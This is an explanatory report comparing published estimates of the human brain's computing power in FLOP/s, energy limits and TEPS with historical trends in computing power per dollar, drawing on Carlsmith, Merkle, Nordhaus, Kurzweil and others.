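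Some evidence does suggest that dendrites are very active. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites of living animals as in the cell bodies, and spikes use energy, so they probably serve some purpose. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed to test a neuron's abilities directly by training a real one on a task their network could learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a neuron could do it. Needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't imply that the neuron has the network's abilities. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. He treats Beniaguev's study as a sign that neurons may be more complex than simple models assume, but not as strong evidence for a figure near 10²¹.

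### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, and the upper figure exceeds Sarpeshkar's estimate. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for synaptic signals.

He then adds the cost of working out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem negligible. But a model may have to check a neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The cost depends on the neuron model:

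| Model of a neuron | Computing per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through the membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | about 10⁷ FLOP every millisecond | about 10²¹ |

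Carlsmith uses the simple unit for his low estimate and the Hodgkin–Huxley model for his high one, though he suspects that model is more detailed than necessary. The range for firing is therefore again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal for learning. A common family of rules for changing synaptic weights takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. The method engineers use to train most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Nobody knows which rule the brain follows, and Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate. Strictly, adding the three allowances would triple the total, but he ignores this as false precision.

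His range includes no extra computation for the brain's other signals. Neurons release chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. The brain also has roughly as many glia (cells long thought only to support neurons) as neurons, and some glia respond to signals at individual synapses. Carlsmith expects such processes to add little computation because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide. He is less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell. If a model has to update them every millisecond, each one takes as much computation as a thousand ordinary synapses that receive one spike a second.

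The estimate could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store as one number. One study suggests that about ten variables capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If that is true across the brain, a model could replace many neurons with a few numbers and need far less computing.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are personal judgments, informed by conversations with more than 30 experts. He acknowledges that his way of finding experts may have favored people inclined toward lower figures.

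### Emulating a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, that is, to run a copy of it in software. The answer depends on how fine the detail in the copy has to be. The figures below are as reported by both Carlsmith and Grace.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Combined activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
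| Spiking neural network | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Chemical concentrations within each cell | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes | States of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Single molecules | Random behavior of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The table spans 28 orders of magnitude, or 93 doublings. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants thought the necessary level lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude. The individual entries are also rough. Carlsmith notes that the spiking-network figure doesn't seem to follow from the method used elsewhere in the table. With 10¹⁵ components, ten FLOP per component per step, and 1,000 steps a second, that method would give 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

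Emulating a brain is a stricter aim than matching its abilities. An emulation is supposed to behave like the brain it copies, with the same memories, habits and mistakes. A machine that only has to match human abilities can leave out whatever doesn't contribute to them. People who build an emulation without knowing which processes matter have to include any that might.

Computer chips show that cautiously allowing for every component can make an estimate far too high. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that copying it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Programmers have also simulated a real chip, a simple processor called the 6502, transistor by transistor.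 The original ran at about a million cycles a second. The simulation ran at a thousand cycles a second, on a computer running at about a billion.

Estimates from researchers who simulate brains are also high. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Henry Markram gave about 10¹⁸ for a very detailed simulation and, in 2018, about 4 × 10²⁹ for one that includes molecules. The supercomputer LineShine already sustains 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, so arithmetic speed alone no longer rules out the less demanding of these simulations. Memory may still be an obstacle. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he couldn't store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the brain's wiring at every time step.

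### Computation by molecules inside cells

The philosopher Paul Thagard objected that these counts leave out the brain's chemistry. He argued in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that the brain is a chemical computer as well as an electrical one, and that most models of the mind wrongly ignore the chemical part.

A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of some 10,000 kinds. Thagard describes the cell as a computer whose inputs are molecules that bind to receptors on its surface and whose outputs are molecules it releases. Inside the cell, proteins switch one another on and off, and a single enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. He cites a proof by Marcelo Magnasco that chemical reactions can perform any computation a digital computer can, and work by Dennis Bray showing that proteins in living cells can act as computing elements.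 Thagard argues that some features of thought, including emotion, are easier to explain at the molecular scale. He does not want to replace existing models, which he compares to maps drawn at different scales.

Thagard also used the argument to estimate the brain's speed, which Carlsmith reports as 10²¹ calculations a second. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Thagard counts proteins as processors by multiplying a billion by 100 billion. Thagard gives the product as 10¹⁷, but it is 10²⁰. If his estimate rests on that count, correcting the error makes the estimate a thousand times larger.

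Carlsmith's general reply to arguments of this kind is that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals at the right times can therefore leave out the proteins, however many there are. Thagard's own examples support this. Liver cells contain as many proteins and also process chemical signals, but he doesn't claim that they produce thought. On his account, thought depends on how the brain's cells interact.

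The reply doesn't show that the right signals take little computation, because even a short answer can take a great deal of work to find. For example, researchers needed about 900 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of one number about 800 bits long. Molecules inside a neuron could in principle be doing something comparably hard before it fires. But many of the reactions Thagard describes take seconds, which limits how much they can contribute to a quick decision. Upinder Bhalla (2014) suggested that chemistry performs about a million computations a second in each neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons that comes to 10¹⁷ a second, which is a ten-thousandth of Thagard's figure and at the top of Carlsmith's range.

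## Estimating the brain from its energy use and internal communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Dividing that power by the minimum energy each operation needs gives an upper limit on how many operations the brain can perform per second. This method doesn't require knowing what the neurons are computing, but the result depends heavily on which operation one picks and how little energy it could take.

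### Merkle's limit on nerve impulses

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle based his estimate on the movement of impulses along axons. The brain can't compute without impulses carrying information from one synapse to the next, and moving them takes a measurable amount of energy.

Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimeter, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. With each jump, a stretch of membrane discharges like a capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it. Merkle worked out the cost in four steps:

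1. Voltage. The inside of a resting neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside, and the extra sodium outside adds the equivalent of 50 more, so V = 0.11 volts.
2. Capacitance. A small gap has about 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the insulated stretch beside it about twice that, so C = 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads.
3. Energy per jump. A capacitor stores ½CV², which here comes to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
4. Jumps per second. Merkle put the brain's power at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of the energy does no useful computing. Ten watts pays for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

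Together, the brain's impulses can therefore travel at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimeters a second. To convert this distance into synaptic operations, Merkle noted that a person recognizes an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal passes through at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimeters. That makes one synapse per millimeter, or 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. As cross-checks, he multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶, and scaled up an estimate for the retina to get 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second.

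Merkle's figure for the energy per jump is more reliable than his conversion to synapses. He assumed small gaps, and thicker or uninsulated fibers use more energy, so his limit on distance errs on the high side. For the conversion, he used a millimeter, the distance between successive synapses on a single route through the brain. But an axon branches and reaches a thousand or more other cells, so the length of axon per synapse is probably much less than a millimeter, which would raise the estimate.

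Merkle also left out the energy that synapses use, and including it lowers the estimate. Carlsmith cites Peter Lennie's figure for the total energy used per spike in the cortex, 2.4 billion molecules of ATP (the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy), or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. Ten watts would power 4 × 10¹⁰ such spikes a second. With a few thousand synapses per neuron, that is about 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second, a twentieth of Merkle's figure. This estimate agrees well with the counting estimates that use low firing rates, but those rates come partly from the same energy figures.

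Merkle also anticipated desktop computers that would perform 10²⁵ gate operations a second, and said each would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. This comparison treats a gate operation, the simplest step in a digital circuit, as equal to an operation in the brain. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors, so if a synaptic operation needs even one such multiplication, the estimated number of people falls by a factor of hundreds.

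### The Landauer ceiling

Merkle's figure for energy per jump applies to axons, and some other mechanism might compute with less energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use for any machine that erases information.

To erase a bit is to put something that could have been in either of two states into one known state. This reduces the number of ways the machine could be arranged, and so reduces its entropy. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

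E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and the 2 stands for the bit's two possible states. The brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, which are at about 310 kelvin, so E is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts then allows about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Carlsmith, like Merkle, divides the brain's power by an energy per operation, but he uses a much smaller energy, the Landauer minimum. Merkle's operation, a one-millimeter jump, uses about 1.7 million times as much. Carlsmith also allows twice as much power, so his ceiling is about 3.5 million times Merkle's, or 22 doublings. He chose 20 watts as a high figure. Most estimates of the brain's power lie between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of that power goes to housekeeping rather than signaling.

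Converting a limit on bit erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, the limit is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An ordinary operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to 9 × 10²⁰. Efficient designs for current multiplier circuits also erase 512 bits at intermediate steps of an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹.

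These limits apply to a digital computer that runs on the brain's power supply, but the brain might compute in a way that erases very little. A machine that adds 5 and 3 and keeps the 3 alongside the answer can always recover the 5, so it has erased no information. In principle, any computation can work like this. Factoring a product of two primes needs no erasures in theory, because each product has only one pair of prime factors, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOP.

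Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in an old one. If each brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough, provided the old bridge is made of brick. If it is made of steel, the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks are enough. Applying the Landauer limit to the brain likewise requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it.

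Two physicists Carlsmith consulted expected something like this. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information, as when the brain reduces trillions of photons reaching the eye to a decision about which way to dodge a rock. Jared Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in computing systems generally. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasure is the default. If evolution had found useful operations that erase nothing, brains could have relied on them from the start.

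Carlsmith was more persuaded by how much energy the brain's parts actually use. Splitting a single ATP molecule releases about 36 times the Landauer minimum, and a cortical spike uses tens of billions of times the minimum. The brain is also warm, noisy and reliant on diffusing chemicals, which makes it difficult to compute with almost no energy loss. It can split at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs to split at least ten to do the work of one FLOP, which would put the limit at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledged that this argument barely relies on Landauer's principle. He considered a requirement above 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s very unlikely and expected even 10²⁰ to be more than enough, but he didn't claim that physics rules out higher figures.

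The Landauer ceiling is too high to narrow the range of plausible estimates. A brain equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about seven million times the Landauer minimum energy per operation. The ceiling also doesn't conflict with estimates of 10²⁵ FLOP/s and above for emulations that track the brain's chemistry, since a simulation can take far more operations than the thing it simulates.

Present computers are even further from the limit. According to Tom's Hardware, LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts while performing 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Its energy use per FLOP is about six billion times the minimum. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support only 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it is about a thousand times more efficient, though LineShine's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic and using shorter numbers would narrow the gap.

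### Traversed edges per second

Computers also have to move data between memory and processors, and on many problems this takes longer than the arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares how well brains and machines communicate internally, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from the supercomputer benchmark Graph500, which builds a huge random graph, a set of nodes joined by lines called edges. The computer starts at one node and finds all of that node's neighbors, then all of their neighbors, and so on through the graph. It repeats the search from 64 random starting points, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. It spends most of the time looking up scattered memory locations and passing messages between processors.

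To rate the brain, AI Impacts treated neurons as nodes, synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal:

1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

AI Impacts described the communication-based estimate as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. Its inputs aren't independent, however, because it uses the counting formula with one operation per signal. The difference is that the machine must deliver that many signals to the right places.

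The comparison ignores communication within neurons. It assumes that the average synapse is used as often as the average neuron fires, which is false if fast-firing neurons have unusually many or few synapses. It also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step of the search. One of the researchers expected this assumption to be off by less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to its message.

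A neuron also has far more connections than a node in the benchmark, with 3,600 to 6,400 incoming and outgoing combined, compared with about 32. AI Impacts argued that this difference matters little because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges. If the brain's connections are mostly local, its graph should be easier to search than a random one.

In November 2014 Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record at 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside the brain's range. Renting hardware that could match the brain's level of communication would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years and reach $100 an hour in roughly seven to thirteen years.

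Scores have since risen well into the range. RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) gives 2.04 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Later that year, NVIDIA announced 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS on 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data center, the top score on the next list. NVIDIA's score exceeds the brain's rate unless the average synapse receives more than about 1.3 to 2.3 signals a second, which is more than Lennie's energy figures suggest.

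However, the record run used a graph with only 35 trillion edges, while the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Graph500 lists Fugaku's graph as having 2⁴³ nodes, or about 140 trillion edges at the benchmark's usual 16 edges per node. Fugaku was half as fast as the record run, but its graph was four times as large, so its run is probably the closer match to the brain.

The brain is still much more energy-efficient than computers. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by efficiency on small graphs, the top machine reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁰ TEPS per watt. At that efficiency, a machine running on the brain's 20 watts would reach 4.5 × 10¹¹ TEPS, between 1/40 and 1/1,400 of the brain's estimated rate. The top machine was tested on a graph of only 67 million nodes, and it would probably be less efficient on a graph the size of a brain.

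### From communication to FLOP/s

AI Impacts also estimated the brain's FLOP/s from its internal communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Carlsmith reports that AI Impacts found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS in eight leading supercomputers. If brains have the same ratio, they perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The ratio depends on what engineers choose to build. Fugaku, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, has a ratio of about 2,000. The H100 cluster has a ratio of about 20,000 if one counts operations on 16-bit numbers. Using the H100 cluster's ratio would raise the brain estimate about 35-fold without any new information about the brain.

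Christiano suggested a simpler method, which compares communication in the brain with communication in a V100 chip. He roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 can move 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution and chip designers are about equally good at balancing communication with computation, the brain probably also computes less than a V100, at under 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

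Comparing memory gives a very different estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is the combined performance of 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which hold as much data as the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would at one byte each. Carlsmith hadn't checked the communication figures in detail and put little weight on them.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates by date. Where Carlsmith scaled up someone else's model, it lists the result under his name.

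| Author | Year | Method | Figure per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | early 1970s | Comparison with computer circuits | 10¹² | Switching operations |
| Moravec | mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | Instructions |
| Merkle | 1989 | Energy, synapse count and retina | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | Synaptic or similar operations |
| Freitas | 1996 | Counting parts | 10¹² | Operations on 64-bit numbers |
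| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Instructions |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Counting parts | 10¹⁷ (upper estimate) | Operations, 5 per signal |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Counting parts | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Calculations, 1 per signal |
| Thagard | 2002 | Counting proteins | 10²¹ | Chemical calculations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Three brain regions | 10¹⁶ | Calculations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Counting parts | 10¹⁹ | Calculations, 1,000 per signal |
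| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ | FLOP, by level of detail |
| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | 2009 | Emulation | over 10¹⁸ | FLOP |
| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | Counting parts | 6 × 10¹⁶ | FLOP, 50 per signal |
| Bhalla | 2014 | Chemistry inside neurons | 10¹⁷ | Chemical computations |
| AI Impacts | about 2015 | Communication | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | Edge traversals |
| Tegmark | 2017 | Counting parts | 10¹⁵ | Operations, 1 per signal |
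| Markram | 2018 | Emulation with molecules | 4 × 10²⁹ | FLOP |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Counting parts | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | FLOP, 1 to 100 per signal |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Image classifier, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | FLOP |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Retina networks, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | FLOP |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Network imitating one neuron, scaled up | about 10²¹ | FLOP |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Landauer's principle | at most 7 × 10²¹ | Bit erasures |

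The estimates haven't converged in fifty years, partly because they measure different things and would differ even if all of them were correct. Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the brain's job, and the emulation researchers estimated how much it would take to copy the brain's workings. The Landauer figure is only the amount of computing that the brain's power supply could support.

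Researchers who use the same formula also disagree about its inputs. Their figures range from 0.1 to 200 for signals per second at each synapse, and from 1 to 1,000 for operations per signal. Those two choices alone can change the result by a factor of two million. Nobody can check the estimates by measuring the speed of a machine that does everything a brain does, because no one has built one.

Carlsmith still thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one. The brain had to evolve from earlier designs, using slow, unreliable cells that grow from a limited genome, so engineers may be able to do the same work with less computing. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing is enough than to show that a smaller amount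 would fail.

He gives a less than 10% chance that the requirement is above 10²¹ FLOP/s, but this still allows a chance of up to nearly one half that it lies between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹. Computing power would have to double about 20 times to cover that range, which would take 40 years at two years per doubling.

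## Measuring computing power per dollar since 1900

The crossing date also depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Gordon Moore's law described the number of components on a chip. Forecasters often use its doubling time of about two years for computing power per dollar, which has grown at a different and much less steady rate.

### From components to speed

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But complicated chips are more likely to be faulty, and the working ones have to cover the cost of the rest. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed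 that this number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his trend line through five points, for 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, found that the annual doubling had held. He was now counting components on the most complex chips, which do not necessarily have the cheapest components. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and designs that wasted less of the surface accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking. But the newest memory chips had little wasted space left, so he thought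 design could contribute at most another factor of four. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures fit this fairly well, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

Caltech professor Carver Mead was the first to call Moore's rule a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. People often quote its doubling time as 18 months. Moore insisted he never said this, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, and he gave it as two years in his 1975 paper.

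Neither of Moore's papers gives a rate for computing speed. In 1965 he only remarked that smaller circuits can run faster without using more power per unit of area. Kurzweil reasoned that every 24 months a chip gets twice as many transistors and also runs twice as fast, because electrons have less far to travel, so its computing power quadruples, which means it doubles every 12 months. He also argued that speed per unit cost is a better measure than the number of transistors, because it includes improvements in how processors are organized, such as working on several instructions at once.

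### Kurzweil's 49 machines

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers, from the tabulating equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. For each one, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation.

Integrated circuits date from about 1958, so Moore's law can't explain the earlier part of this series. Kurzweil counted four earlier technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, and individual transistors. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Growth continues because engineers move to a new technology when the old one slows down. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips by 2019.

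Kurzweil's points curve upward because the doubling time shrank. He put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. He took this as evidence of double exponential growth and later fitted a formula to the trend.

The one-year figure probably describes only the last part of the series. Kurzweil also wrote that performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the first programmable computers of the Second World War. At his rates, about two of those doublings came before 1950 and eight between 1950 and 1966. If he meant performance per dollar, that leaves about 22 for the next 35 years, or one every 19 months.

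### Nordhaus's history from the human clerk

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, is a separate and more detailed history of computing costs. It compares 253 devices and starts from arithmetic done by hand. Its unit is the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. For devices before about 1944, he relied mainly on the time they took to add. For early electronic computers, he used formulas that combine calculating speed with memory and the length of the numbers handled. For recent machines, he used benchmarks, which are sets of programs that time a computer on tasks like compressing files or playing chess. Errors could build up across the linked tests, so he checked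 them by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Using one of the older formulas, he calculated that the computer's performance was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times that of hand calculation, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ from the linked tests.

Nordhaus also estimated what a machine costs to use, whereas Kurzweil took only its price. Nordhaus charged 10% of the price per year for interest and 10% for depreciation, spread the total over 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. Before running costs, a $1,000 machine costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour.

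By his figures, computers became about 2 trillion times as fast as hand calculation between 1850 and 2006. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation. Wages rose over the same period, so an hour's pay bought 73 trillion times as much computing.

A 7-trillion-fold fall in cost is about 43 halvings, or one every 3.7 years. That average depends heavily on the starting date, because the cost fell little in the first century. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the study, measured from 1900 and found growth of 30 to 35% a year, a doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years.

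Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds per addition task, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan averaged 120.

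The break in the trend came around 1944, though Nordhaus couldn't statistically rule out neighboring years. The table converts his estimates of how fast costs fell into doubling times for computing power per dollar.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear growth |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
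| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus and Kurzweil roughly agree about the period after World War II. Nordhaus's average doubling time is 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and 1.1 years after that. They disagree widely about the earlier period. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 amounts to a 10,000-fold improvement, but Nordhaus's trend for the same 40 years gives about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945.

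Part of the difference probably comes from the cost of labor. In Nordhaus's figures for the late nineteenth century, a million computations on a typical machine cost as much as 53 hours of wages. The machine was about 6.5 times as fast as hand calculation, so an operator needed about 43 hours to do them. If the operator's pay made up most of the cost, a cheaper machine would have made little difference to Nordhaus's series, though it would have raised Kurzweil's. The early data are also poor. Nordhaus had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three.

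Nordhaus found that progress sped up sharply in about 1945 and again in about 1985, but slowed between those dates for reasons he couldn't identify. This differs from the steady acceleration that Kurzweil described. The difference matters for forecasting because a doubling time that had been shrinking steadily should be expected to go on shrinking, while two separate jumps are much weaker evidence that another is coming.

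### The world's computers and one brain

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* that all the world's general-purpose computers together could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second in 2007. This capacity had grown 58% a year since 1986, doubling every 18 months. The growth doesn't measure computing power per dollar, because it also reflects people buying more computers.

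Mother Jones (2011) quotes the study's comparison of the 2007 total for the world's computers with the brain. The study puts the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain at 10¹⁷ a second and calls the two numbers similar. USC's announcement of the study described them as of the same general order of magnitude. But they differ by a factor of 64, or six doublings. Hilbert's page about the study accordingly equates the world's computers in 2007 with 64 people, and says that they had equaled one brain in 1999.

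The figure of 10¹⁷ must count impulses arriving at synapses, since 100 billion neurons firing 1,000 times a second would send only 10¹⁴. It is also a maximum. At an average of one signal a second per synapse, the brain's total is 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, and the world's computers in 2007 would equal 20,000 to 36,000 brains. On that estimate, they had already passed one brain by 1986, when the series begins. Both estimates assume that an instruction is equivalent to a nerve impulse, which the study didn't test.

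The total also leaves out most of the world's computing. Naik (2014), in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Hilbert and López's data to report that general-purpose machines did 40% of all computation in 1986 but only 3% in 2007. Chips built for a single job did the rest. Including them would multiply the 2007 total by more than 30 and shorten the doubling time to about 14 months. Video game consoles made up a quarter of the general-purpose capacity in 2007.

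### How the choice of data changes the trend

Researchers who plot computing per dollar must choose which machines to include. Kurzweil chose what he called famous ones, and a machine may be famous because it was unusually good for its time. Large machines also tend to deliver less speed per dollar. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer with a 2002 list price of $50 million cost about 34 times as much per operation as a 2004 Dell personal computer. A series that moved from supercomputers to personal computers would show about five doublings in computing per dollar from that change alone.

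The estimated rate of progress also depends on how speed is measured. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months. One set showed performance per dollar doubling every 2.9 years, and the other every 1.8 years. The tests' publishers couldn't explain the difference when he asked. For 1992 to 2002, tests based on office and other everyday programs gave a doubling time of 1.3 years, compared with 1.1 years in his own series.

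Many recent series use theoretical peak speed instead of test programs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI systems run. Peak speeds are easy to find and compare, but they can give a misleading trend. If memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, the speed users actually get will fall further behind the peak with every generation of chips.

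Estimates also depend on how researchers count costs. Our World in Data uses the purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. An hourly cost also depends on how much the machine is used. Under Nordhaus's method, a $1,000 machine costs 10 cents an hour if it runs for 2,000 hours a year, but only 2.3 cents if it runs all the time. Moving work from office desktops to busy data centers can therefore cut the measured cost of computing to about a quarter, even if the machines don't improve. Rental prices usually include the owner's running costs and profit, so they can rise when chips are scarce even if the hardware is improving.

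Official price statistics, which track whole computers, show much slower progress. The US government's price index for personal computers halved every 2.4 years between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing halved every 1.2 years over nearly the same period. The rates differ partly because the government indexes were based on a computer's parts and features rather than its performance, and partly because a buyer pays for much more than calculation. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell computer cost $218, and the rest of the price covered things like the hard drive, case and software.

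### Counting less precise operations

Chips also perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data counts only 32-bit operations to keep old and new chips comparable, so its chart leaves out much of the speed that AI developers now get from shorter numbers.

The gains are smaller when the number format stays the same. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Shorter formats and circuits designed for AI arithmetic added further gains. These figures are for speed per chip, and some of the growth came from more expensive chips.

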